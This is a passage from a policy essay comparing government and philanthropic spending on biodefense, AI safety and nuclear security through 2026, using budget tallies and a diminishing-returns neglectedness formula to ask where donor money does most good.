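The gap does not depend much on which baseline is used. The 2026 figures are the president's request, and Congress provided different amounts. At the 2025 levels Congress provided, the gap would still be about $33.5 billion, because the 2026 request proposed an increase for NIH almost as large as its cuts to the other agencies.

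The estimate of need is much less certain. ASPR calls the figures for 2027 to 2029 "professional judgement", and the agencies made them without weighing other claims on the budget. BARDA's need rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, then drops to $8.5 billion in 2028. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories that would receive much of this money, asked for far less. For 2027 it recommended $1.4 billion for BARDA, $1.0 billion for Project BioShield and $410 million for pandemic flu. Together these cover roughly the same work as ASPR's BARDA line but total about a fifth as much. The industry was presumably asking for what Congress might grant. Its pandemic flu figure is only modestly above the $335 million that Congress gave for 2025, according to the Alliance's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025).

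In the previous edition, which covered 2023 to 2027, ASPR estimated that the stockpile would need $6.7 billion more than its 2023 funding for Ebola, smallpox, radiological and nuclear products. In the new edition, ASPR reduced its estimates for four anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products because the earlier estimates were inconsistent with past appropriations and manufacturing capacity. The 2026 figure is therefore below the cost of meeting the government's own requirements, at least for the stockpile.

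BARDA pays to develop a product and makes the first purchases, and the stockpile is then supposed to replace doses as they expire. Two products moved from BARDA to the stockpile in 2025, and up to eleven more are due to follow by 2029. Many of these products have no other buyer, and ASPR warns that if the stockpile cannot afford them, they may disappear, along with the government's investment in developing them. An extra dollar for the stockpile could therefore be worth more than an extra dollar for new research, even though BARDA's funding gap is more than six times the stockpile's.

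Prashant Yadav, a medical supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the budget lacks a cohesive plan for choosing among the agencies if Congress provides less. The gap averages $11 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, more than any foundation could fill. Without such a plan, donors can't easily tell which part of the gap Congress will leave unfunded.

### What private donors add

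There appears to be no database of private biosecurity grants like the one for nuclear funders, and adding up the main funders' giving would produce a misleading total. Sentinel Bio, a smaller grantmaker that works only on biosecurity, shares Coefficient Giving's focus on the worst outbreaks, but Gates and Wellcome give much more broadly. They also support CEPI, an international vaccine fund that takes government money too. Anyone who counts Gates's malaria and tuberculosis grants as biosecurity would also have to count public spending on those diseases, most of which is missing from biodefense budgets.

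Zaremba wrote in 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a program with four parts, including biosecurity, but he gave no breakdown. An even split would put about $33 million into biosecurity, but the real share could be much higher or lower, and the grants may run for several years. The foundation also expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead". If 1 percent of that went to biosecurity, it would be $250 million, about what the government requested for prevention in 2023, according to OMB's table.

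Without a reliable private total, the clearest comparison is what each $100 million of private money would be worth against different public budgets.

| Public spending | Amount | $100 million is |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS working group's total, before the 2026 request | $30.3 billion | 0.3% |
| OMB's total, 2023 request | $11.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Countermeasures at four health agencies, 2025 | $6.7 billion | 1.5% |
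| Programs only for biodefense, 2014 request | $835 million | 12% |
| OMB's prevention line, 2023 request | $264 million | 38% |

Even if donors gave $500 million a year to biosecurity, they would add less than 5 percent to OMB's total. But a few large grants could rival federal spending on preventing engineered pandemics, which must be smaller than the prevention line because that line covers biological incidents of all kinds. The estimate that $100 million equals 38 percent of the prevention line may be too high. If OMB's summary was right and prevention got 6 percent, the line would be about $676 million and the share would be 15 percent. Some of the $2.9 billion that OMB did not sort may also go to prevention, which would lower the share. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that prevention had received less than 2 percent of federal bioweapons money since 2001.

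Donors have also paid for some of the work of tallying biodefense spending. Friedrichs writes in *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* that the Gates Foundation supported the CSIS working group's report. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which also relies on donors, called for a federal crosscut of biodefense spending in 2015 and again in 2018. The law that later required one divides biodefense into nearly the same categories as the commission's 2018 report, though that doesn't prove the commission caused the law. The commission, which has a tiny budget, may have helped Congress see for the first time what it was spending billions on.

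None of the federal tallies has a line for DNA synthesis screening. Companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking both the sequence and the customer so that nobody can simply buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Friedrichs writes that the government and industry have put too little money into screening, and that the Trump administration dropped a requirement for sellers to track their customers. His group wants a new unit in the Commerce Department to oversee biosafety and biosecurity. In OMB's crosscut, the whole department had $4 million for biodefense in 2022, compared with NASA's $50 million. A single medium-sized grant could exceed the Commerce Department's total.

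A foundation can pay for free screening software or help write a standard, but it can't make a company use either one. The CSIS group's main proposal on screening would require every institution subject to American law or funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. The rule would cost the Treasury little, and much of the expense would fall on the companies and their customers. It could still do more for biosecurity than a large increase in spending by the government or foundations.

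## Spending on AI safety before 2023 and since

Donors have usually outspent governments on AI safety, at least by the most common way of counting, whereas in nuclear security and biodefense private money is a small addition to large public budgets. The size of donors' lead in AI safety before 2023 depends mostly on whether government research into making AI systems reliable counts as safety work.

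### Private grants before 2023

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran one of the first grant programs for AI safety, distributing about $7 million of a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became the main funder. In 2017 it gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

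Published estimates of the whole field's spending in those years are rough. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later estimated about $50 million for the same year. Both estimates, like most of the grants, came from people close to the effective altruism movement, so the estimators knew the grants well but had less reason to look for government programs.

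The low end of Ord's range looks too low, since the OpenAI and CSET grants alone came to $21 million a year in 2019 if spread evenly over their terms. But it's debatable whether either grant was entirely for safety. OpenAI was building more capable AI as well as studying how to control it, and CSET works on many questions of technology and national security, such as China's access to advanced chips. Counting only research on controlling AI systems would exclude much of both grants and might give a total nearer the middle of Ord's range. The $50 million figure is best read as a generous total.

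### What governments were paying for

Governments spent close to nothing in 2020 on work aimed specifically at preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. No country had an AI safety institute, and no legislature had set aside money for the problem.

Governments paid for research on making AI systems more dependable. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a program on explainable AI to build systems whose decisions people could follow. In 2019 it started another on defending AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. Both overlapped with AI Next, a campaign for which DARPA announced more than $2 billion in 2018, mostly for other goals such as new uses of AI and more efficient hardware. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, also supported work on reliable machine learning.

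No one seems to have added up federal spending on AI robustness and explainability research. SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security, tried to track five years of federal AI research spending and found that agencies don't report it in any standard or timely way (SCSP 2024). Late and irregular budgets make individual programs even harder to track.

The unknown part of government spending could easily have been large enough to change the donors' share substantially. If DARPA spent its $2 billion evenly over five years, it spent $400 million a year. If a twentieth of that went to robust and explainable AI, governments spent $20 million on safety in 2020, and the donors' $50 million was 71 percent of the total. If a tenth did, governments spent $40 million and the donors' share was 56 percent. Neither fraction is an estimate, but both are modest, and either would mean that donors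 provided a majority of the money rather than nearly all of it.

There is a decent case for leaving DARPA out, because its managers wanted soldiers and analysts to be able to trust their tools. They weren't asking what would happen if a system more capable than its operators pursued the wrong goal, and a method for explaining why a program labeled a photo as a tank may not help much with that problem.

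Tallies of AI safety funding counted research on adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model holds up against inputs designed to fool it, when Open Philanthropy paid for it but not when the Pentagon did. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave grants for this research to researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities. DARPA's 2019 program was on the same subject. The tallies sorted spending by the funder's motive, and since few officials shared the donors' motive before 2023, donors were bound to appear to provide almost all the funding.

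The claim that AI safety was neglected is truer of some problems than of others. Hardly any public money went to research on controlling systems more capable than people, so a donor in 2020 could reasonably expect a grant for it to fund work that nobody else would. A donor interested in robustness would have had to find out what DARPA and NSF were already supporting in the same departments, and sometimes in the same laboratories.

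### Britain's institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023. Its original remit covered both safety and building up Britain's own AI capabilities. Within months it was concentrating on the risks of the most advanced models, and in November it became the institute now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

The government promised AISI £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The review set departments' running costs for three years and their investment budgets for four, so this averages between £60 million and £80 million a year.

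On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It gave no yearly breakdown. The sum is about $161 million, by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, almost exactly the size of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution. If AISI spends the new money over the same three or four years as the old, its budget will be between £90 million and £120 million a year.

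The headline figure in *Budget 2026* (Koopman 2026) was more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together, nearly six times AISI's share. Most of the £415 million that the Treasury listed under AI security is not for AISI either. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, of which the AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million, and £130 million for using AI to find software flaws and defend against cyberattacks. These programs protect the country with AI or from people who misuse it, while AISI studies the models themselves. A total for all three fields has to count the £165 million under either biosecurity or AI safety, since counting it under both would inflate the public total by more than AISI's whole increase.

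### The American center

The Biden administration set up the US institute in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it as CAISI in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research for 2026. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, which tests the most advanced models, according to the congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. In April 2026 more than two dozen organisations, led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the House for more funding for NIST's AI work in general, without naming a sum (ARI (2026)).

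The administration also wants a larger center. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists its current funding as $11.0 million, slightly more than the congressional figure, and the request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. Both authors are NIST officials, and Gates runs the budget office. The extra $17.0 million would pay for leading the government's tests of commercial models, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and for analyzing the best Chinese models. The same request would cut laboratory programs at NIST, the center's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

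The House bill to write the center into law would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported, which is less than the president proposed. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He has also said the right figure is probably close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports giving the center more resources.

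Congress had not passed the 2027 appropriation by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. A stopgap law that the House cleared on 1 September funds agencies until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five draft bills on 12 November, one of which would provide $81.1 billion for the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and other science agencies (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). House and Senate negotiators still had to agree on funding levels (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so the center's budget is presumably still about $11 million.

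More money would not fix all of the center's problems. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If the center doesn't resume publishing, outsiders will learn little from its work even if its budget grows, and a private group that publishes its tests will become more useful to them.

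### The EU and other institutes

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is harder to fit into the comparison because it both enforces rules on general-purpose models and promotes the use of AI in Europe. Adding its whole cost to AISI's would mix regulation and industrial policy with research on dangerous models. But leaving it out would understate what governments do, since the office can require companies to hand over information, which no grantee can do.

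In 2024, Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, but their budgets are hard to separate because they share staff and money with existing research bodies. None of them is likely to spend as much as AISI.

### Private grants in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's public grants database lists 226 grants for 2025, totaling about $400 million, from the two funds that cover AI. That is eight times 80,000 Hours' estimate of worldwide AI safety spending in 2020. The total may be slightly too high, because one of the funds also supports work on other global catastrophes, or too low, because Coefficient doesn't publish every grant.

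Other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, granted about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into an AI safety program. Together with Coefficient's grants, these total roughly $535 million.

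For 2026 the equivalent figure is about $1.5 billion, but most of it is a projection. Coefficient expects to give around $1 billion. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year. That estimate would be wrong if one or two very large gifts account for much of the rise, as they could. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million, though some of that may go to its other causes, such as animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences together may add about $50 million.

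These sums probably overlap a little, because funders sometimes give to one another or advise on the same gift. Subtracting a fifth for overlap and optimistic estimates would still leave $1.2 billion, more than twice the 2025 total.

### The new AI fortunes

Much larger figures have appeared since the leading AI companies' valuations rose sharply. They cover money at very different stages, and most of it is not for AI safety.

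| Source | Amount | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $400 million | Awarded | Mostly AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation, first AI resilience grants | Over $130 million | Close to final when announced in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| OpenAI Foundation, within a year | At least $1 billion | Promised | Several programs |
| OpenAI Foundation, in the years ahead | $25 billion | Expected, no date | AI resilience and life sciences |
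| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion | Pledged in shares | Mainly other than safety |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledged in shares | Left to the founders |
| AI wealth as a whole | About $40 billion a year | Forecast | All causes |

According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026. Its giving so far shows that much of its money will go to causes other than AI safety. The first $100 million went to life sciences, to prevent and treat diseases such as Alzheimer's, and the foundation has a separate program for jobs. If model safety received an equal quarter of the first AI resilience grants, it would get roughly three times CAISI's annual budget. Zaremba wants some of that program's money to support independent institutions that evaluate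 models, so the foundation would be funding much the same work that CAISI and AISI do.

Anthropic's company pledge is even less about safety. Pollard reported that the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, which made the promised 5 percent worth about $75 billion. (Olson's figure of $100 billion assumed a value of $2 trillion.) Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. It named the effects of AI on jobs as one possibility, and has already committed $200 million to that subject. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

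The company's other giving follows the same pattern. Its Claude Corps program pays fellows to work at nonprofits and offers at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each and free use of the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). This may help the nonprofits, but it adds nothing to research on AI risk.

The founders' pledges are more likely to reach AI safety, because several founders have long been interested in effective altruism and the dangers of AI. But the founders have not tied the money to any field or date. Employees' gifts may matter sooner. By Olson's account, about half the staff take part in donation matching. Early hires could get three dollars from the company for each dollar they gave.

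Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that he expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan stresses that the figure comes from a model, which assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic has now done so. The forecast covers every cause from universities to malaria, and Berger has an interest in the subject because Coefficient hopes to advise the new donors.

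A small fraction of the $40 billion would be enough to change the field of AI safety. One percent would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient's AI grants for 2025. Five percent would be $2 billion, more than all private funders together expect to give in 2026. It is unclear which figure is closer to what AI safety will receive, and donors who can't yet sell their shares may not know either.

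### The ratio in 2020, 2023 and 2026

The table leaves out pledges and forecasts of future wealth, companies' spending on their own safety teams, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose spending on model safety is unknown but probably too small to matter here. The private figure for 2023 covers only Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million for AI safety that year, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The narrow public figure for 2023 assumes that Britain spread its £100 million over two years. The narrow figure for 2026 is the sum of AISI's £60 million to £80 million, CAISI's $11 million and Canada's $7 million. The wider figure adds $40 million every year for robust and explainable AI, again a guess of a tenth of DARPA's campaign.

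| Year | Private | Public, narrow | Public, wider | Private dollars per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | $50 million | Near zero | $40 million | Almost all private, or 1.3 on the wider base |
| 2023 | $46 million or more | $62 million | $102 million | 0.7, or 0.5 on the wider base |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion (expected) | $98–125 million | $138–165 million | 12–15, or 9–11 on the wider base |

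By this count governments spent more than donors in 2023, though the private figure covers only one funder. Donors have since spent far more than governments, even though AISI's budget has grown. The 2026 row is the least settled, but even with the 2025 donor total of $535 million in place of the 2026 one, donors would still outspend governments by at least four to one on the narrow base. The increases now under discussion would not close the gap. If Congress gave CAISI the full $100 million that Obernolte wants and Britain spent its extra £120 million over three years, the narrow public total would be about $250 million a year, a sixth of what donors expect to give in 2026.

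In 2020, the choice of which government spending to count determined whether donors appeared to be nearly alone or only slightly ahead of governments. In 2026, a guess of $40 million for government research barely changes the ratio. But that guess is based on a campaign announced in 2018, and federal spending on AI has probably risen substantially since. Governments would have to spend around $1.4 billion a year on robust and explainable AI to match donors, which is possible if the count includes every military and university project with reliability among its aims.

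## The case for giving where governments spend least

Donors built most of the AI safety field while governments were spending almost nothing on it. Many of these donors acted on principle, as members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given amount of money or time does the most good. Its funders and researchers argue that an extra dollar usually does the most good when spent on a large problem that few others are funding.

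The standard example used by advocates of this approach is childhood vaccination. Donors underfunded it in the 1990s, and during the 2000s wider coverage in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Then Gavi, the international vaccine fund, and others funded most of the cheap opportunities. The cheapest programs now available to donors, such as malaria medicine, cost about $3,000 per life saved.

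Neglect is one of several criteria these funders use. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* lists it with importance and tractability (how readily a funder could bring about progress).

### Diminishing returns as a formula

A more exact version comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale, V, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability, s, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. If each doubling does the same amount of good, the benefit B grows with the logarithm of total spending S:

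B = k × ln(S)

Here k is a constant for the field. A doubling of spending adds k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, and by definition it also adds V × s, so k is V × s divided by 0.69. The value of the marginal dollar is the slope of this curve:

value of the marginal dollar = k / S

If two fields have the same k and one receives ten times as much money, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good in the better-funded field.

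Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason in *Areas of endeavour* to expect a logarithmic curve in particular. He assumed a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful the solutions are. Suppose ten projects cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million, all equally useful. Funders who start with the cheapest get ten successes for the first $10 million, ten more for the next $100 million and the last ten for another $1 billion.

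Real funders don't know the costs in advance, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite case, in which they spread money evenly over every problem at once. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, doubling total spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under a logarithmic model. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. The logarithm is a fair approximation for the middle of a field's life, but he warned that it can break down near the beginning and the end.

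### How much public money counts

Governments also spend on these problems, but not always on the part a donor cares about. If P is private spending, G is public spending, and w is the fraction of public money that serves the donor's purpose, then effective spending is P + wG and the marginal dollar is worth k / (P + wG), where k is a constant.

In *Nuclear weapons*, the charity 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend something like $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. It counts this as $1 billion, a w of 0.1, because it thinks most of the money goes to keeping weapons from terrorists and new states, and little to preventing a war between the states that already have them. The charity says it is "extremely uncertain" about the $1 billion. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told the charity that rivalry between the Navy, Army and Air Force shapes American military spending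 far more than strategy does.

The table applies three values of w to the figures from the previous sections. For nuclear security, P is Toma's $47 million and G is the $2.65 billion the United States spends on nonproliferation and threat reduction. For biodefense, G is OMB's $11.3 billion, and P is an assumed $100 million because no reliable private total exists. For AI safety, G includes the guess of $40 million for research on robust and explainable AI. If k is the same in all three fields, a lower number means that the marginal dollar is worth more.

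| Effective spending | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | $47 million | $312 million | $2.7 billion |
| Biodefense | $100 million | $1.23 billion | $11.4 billion |
| AI safety, 2020 | $50 million | $54 million | $90 million |
| AI safety, 2026 | $1.5 billion | $1.52 billion | $1.65 billion |

In 2026, a donor who ignores public money (w = 0) or counts a tenth of it (w = 0.1) should put nuclear security first, biodefense second and AI safety last. As w rises, AI safety passes biodefense at 0.13 and nuclear security at about 0.58. A donor who counts every public dollar in full (w = 1) should put AI safety first and biodefense last.

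Biodefense's place in this order is the least certain. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts philanthropy for pandemic prevention at $1 billion a year, ten times the figure assumed here. At $1 billion, biodefense would already rank behind AI safety at a w of 0.05.

Donors can compare themselves with a broad or a narrow public budget, because only the product wG, the budget G times the fraction w that counts as effective spending, affects the result. 80,000 Hours' estimate of $1 billion in effective spending on nuclear risk is 10 percent of its own $10 billion figure, 38 percent of American nonproliferation spending, or 0.8 percent of what the nine nuclear states spend on their weapons, and all three give the same marginal value. Applying a fraction suited to one budget to a different budget gives the wrong result. The charity's *Preventing catastrophic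 pandemics* cites an estimate of about $130 billion a year for preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks worldwide. A tenth of that is $13 billion, but the charity puts effective spending on pandemics in the same range as its $1 billion for nuclear risk, so it must be using a w of around 1 percent.

Coefficient Giving uses both low and high values of w. When it chooses fields, it looks for neglect "particularly" by other major philanthropists, which implies a low w. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria*, its biomedical team often compares total public and private funding with the burden of a disease, which implies a w close to 1. Both choices can be sensible, since a government grant for a tuberculosis vaccine does much the same job as a private one, while a warhead factory and a peace institute do different jobs.

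A donor who leaves out public money must also lower k. If w is 0.1 for nuclear security, doubling the $47 million of private money would raise effective spending by only 15 percent, from $312 million to $359 million, and would do about a fifth as much good as doubling effective spending. If the donor divides by $47 million and keeps the k for the whole field, the result will be 6.6 times too high. 80,000 Hours usually counts only money that people deliberately aim at a problem, and corrects for the rest by lowering its estimate of solvability. This method is legitimate, but it is easy to leave out the other money and forget to lower solvability.

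### AI safety in 2020 and in 2026

In 2020, AI safety did well at every value of w, the weight given to public money. At w = 0, it was level with nuclear security. At w = 0.1, a marginal dollar in AI safety was worth nearly six times as much as one in nuclear security and 23 times as much as one in biodefense, and the lead was larger when public money was counted in full. Two donors who disagreed completely about the usefulness of governments could therefore both choose AI safety, as long as they thought its k was in the same range as the other fields'.

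Private spending has since risen thirtyfold, so by the formula the marginal dollar is worth a thirtieth of what it was, if k has not changed. The size of that fall depends on how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, a charity that recommends global health programs. On that curve, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.375, so thirty times the money divides it by only 3.6. Nuclear security's advantage at w = 0.1 also shrinks, from about five times to less than two. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps become small enough for other considerations to outweigh them.

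The main parameter is k. To match nuclear security at w = 0.1 on the logarithmic curve, AI safety now needs a k about five times as large. Someone who shares 80,000 Hours' view of the risks will readily accept that. The charity puts the existential risk from nuclear war, the chance that it permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at around 0.01 percent, and ranks the risks from advanced AI highest of all. It also notes that since 2020 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the arrival of general AI has fallen from 50 years away to five. If the problem becomes critical soon, others will have less time to notice it, but a grant will also have less time to work.

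But k depends on the donor's values as well as the facts about the risk. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that nuclear war has roughly a one in ten chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and it cites median forecasts of 1 to 3 percent for a biological catastrophe of the same size. So nuclear war looks several times worse to a donor who wants to prevent deaths among people now living. The order reverses for a donor who wants to prevent extinction. The same forecasters put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100, while 80,000 Hours thinks doubtful models of nuclear winter somewhat inflate even the lower extinction estimates for nuclear war.

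AI safety may be shorter of people than of money. 80,000 Hours thinks about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned and under control. Its scoring table treats a field with 1,000 workers as being as crowded as one with $100 million a year, and when the two measures differ, it uses the one that shows more resources. In 2026 that is money, by a factor of fifteen. The two figures may not cover quite the same work, though, and some of the money will pay for computing or for later years.

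The formula also uses one year's spending, which suits work that donors must keep paying for, such as malaria nets. For research that only has to succeed once, 80,000 Hours counts all spending in the field's history. This strengthens the case for AI safety, because more than half of the private money ever given to it probably arrived in 2025 and 2026, while governments have paid for nonproliferation for decades. Counting this way is less suitable for work with no end point, such as keeping unofficial talks with Russia going.

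Some of the neglect is now in particular areas within AI safety. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a survey commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covered 34 areas and 77 organisations. It found that communication and advocacy aimed at getting policies carried out were short of money and people. The charity 80,000 Hours counts only tens of people working on many AI risks other than loss of control. A donor who still wants to give where spending is lowest can fund these areas. However, 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and a donor who counts only the spending on advocacy has to count only its benefits.

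Before 2023, a donor with only a rough idea of k could choose AI safety over the other two fields on the grounds that it was neglected. In 2026, that choice depends mostly on how likely and how bad the donor thinks an AI catastrophe would be.

### Very small fields and very hard problems

The formula gives absurd results for tiny fields if taken literally. As S approaches zero, the value of the next dollar grows without limit, so a problem nobody has thought of would rank above all others. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

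Returns may increase at first. A lone researcher has no colleagues to check the work and no conference to present it at, so the tenth person to join may add more than the second. The charity accepts that this can happen when fewer than 100 people work on an issue, though it notes that the first people in a field also learn whether the problem is worth working on. AI safety as a whole is now well past that size. But three of the largest nuclear nonprofits, the Arms Control Association, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Ploughshares Fund, had about 70 staff between them. Any single specialty in nuclear policy could be so small that a modest grant would achieve nothing unless other funders followed.

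*Against neglectedness*, another Forum post, makes a related objection about work that has little value until it is finished. A method for verifying that a state has dismantled a warhead is worth little when it is 80 percent complete. Cotton-Barratt's work on single problems offers a partial answer. If nobody knows whether a problem will take $10 million or $1 billion to solve, each doubling of the money adds a similar chance of solving it, so the expected benefit is still roughly logarithmic. This answer suits a donor who can accept a high chance of achieving nothing, but it doesn't help when the difficulty is known and the money is plainly too little.

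The more damaging possibility is that others stay away because they have looked and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours concedes that research on ageing gets little money partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. In the formula, k accounts for difficulty, but donors have to guess k, while they can look up S in a budget. If a field is ten times as neglected because it is ten times as hard, the two cancel out, and its neglect gives donors no reason to prefer it.

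The charity replies that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, and that such reasons are common. Future generations cannot vote or buy anything, so governments and markets undervalue them. Someone who cares about them a hundred times as much as the average person should expect to find opportunities about a hundred times as good, by that person's own standards. This argument is persuasive for AI safety before 2023, when few officials had considered the problem. It is weaker for nuclear security, which governments have studied closely since 1945, although mostly with their own country's safety in mind.

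*Against neglectedness* also argues that a low spending total is much weaker evidence than even a brief look at the problem itself. Coefficient Giving works roughly this way. It talks to a few experts about a promising cause, investigates further if it still looks good, and says it will hold off on entering some fields if it can't find the right person to run the program. Such a funder treats low spending as a reason to start looking, so the objection applies mainly to donors who rely on the totals alone.

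### The value of a nuclear grant after MacArthur

MacArthur's departure was a natural test of the argument because it removed nearly a third of private nuclear funding without any change in the risk. Christian Ruhl, who studied nuclear war for Founders Pledge, argued that philanthropic funding had become so small that one rich donor could double it. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that he should have considered all spending on nuclear risk. Using a total of about $4 billion a year, taken from an older range of estimates by 80,000 Hours, they calculated that losing all private funding would cut spending by only about 1 percent.

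Much of this dispute is about w. If private giving fell from $47 million to $32 million, then under the formula the marginal dollar became 47 percent more valuable if public money counts for nothing (w = 0), 5 percent more valuable if w = 0.1, and 0.6 percent more valuable if w = 1. Longview's planned entry would have reduced the loss in private giving to $5 million, and the increase in the marginal dollar's value at w = 0.1 to less than 2 percent.

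Ruhl answered that the government figure included a great deal of spending that barely affects the risk of war. He noted that the largest single grant under nuclear issues in the funders' database was an American agency's payment for storing spent fuel in Maryland. The critics replied that preventing the spread of weapons, guarding the material for them and keeping warheads from malfunctioning all make nuclear war less likely. They also thought it circular to discount public money for being ineffective, since the point of looking at neglect is to learn where money is effective.

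The charge of circularity is fair, but it applies to both sides, because setting w at 1 is also a judgment about effectiveness, and a poor one for a budget that includes fuel storage. A donor needs to know something about what the public programs do before the total is useful. A donor who knows enough might skip the formula and estimate the value of a grant directly, as the critics recommended. Ruhl had tried this for the whole field, and estimated that doubling spending on nuclear security would save a life for about every $1,550. That is about half the $3,000 it takes to save a life with malaria medicine, but the estimate depends on guesses about the likelihood of war that nobody can check.

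Another argument for giving after MacArthur left doesn't depend on totals. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which saves donors' money for future emergencies, had paid $2,000 for Toma's analysis. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, by the advisers who recommended the grant, concluded that the shortfall was smaller than some press coverage suggested, but that a new donor might have unusual influence because grantees in search of a funder would be more willing to change what they did. Some groups had been on what Toma called "philanthropic life support" and were better closed, so replacing all the lost money would have kept them open.

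This amounts to a temporary rise in k, and Founders Pledge described it as a brief opportunity. MacArthur's last grants ran through 2023. By late 2026, most of the staff who were going to leave have left, and the Carnegie consortium's $5 million a year is about the size of the gap Toma forecast. A group still without a main funder could be an excellent choice, but MacArthur's exit is no longer much of a reason to prefer the field as a whole.

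### Work that governments will not fund

Defenders of nuclear philanthropy also reply to critics who cite billions in government spending that no government will pay a group to campaign against its own missile program. Ruhl added that much of the public money that reaches think tanks supports existing programs and conventional opinions. For work that challenges them, the size of public budgets is irrelevant and w is close to zero.

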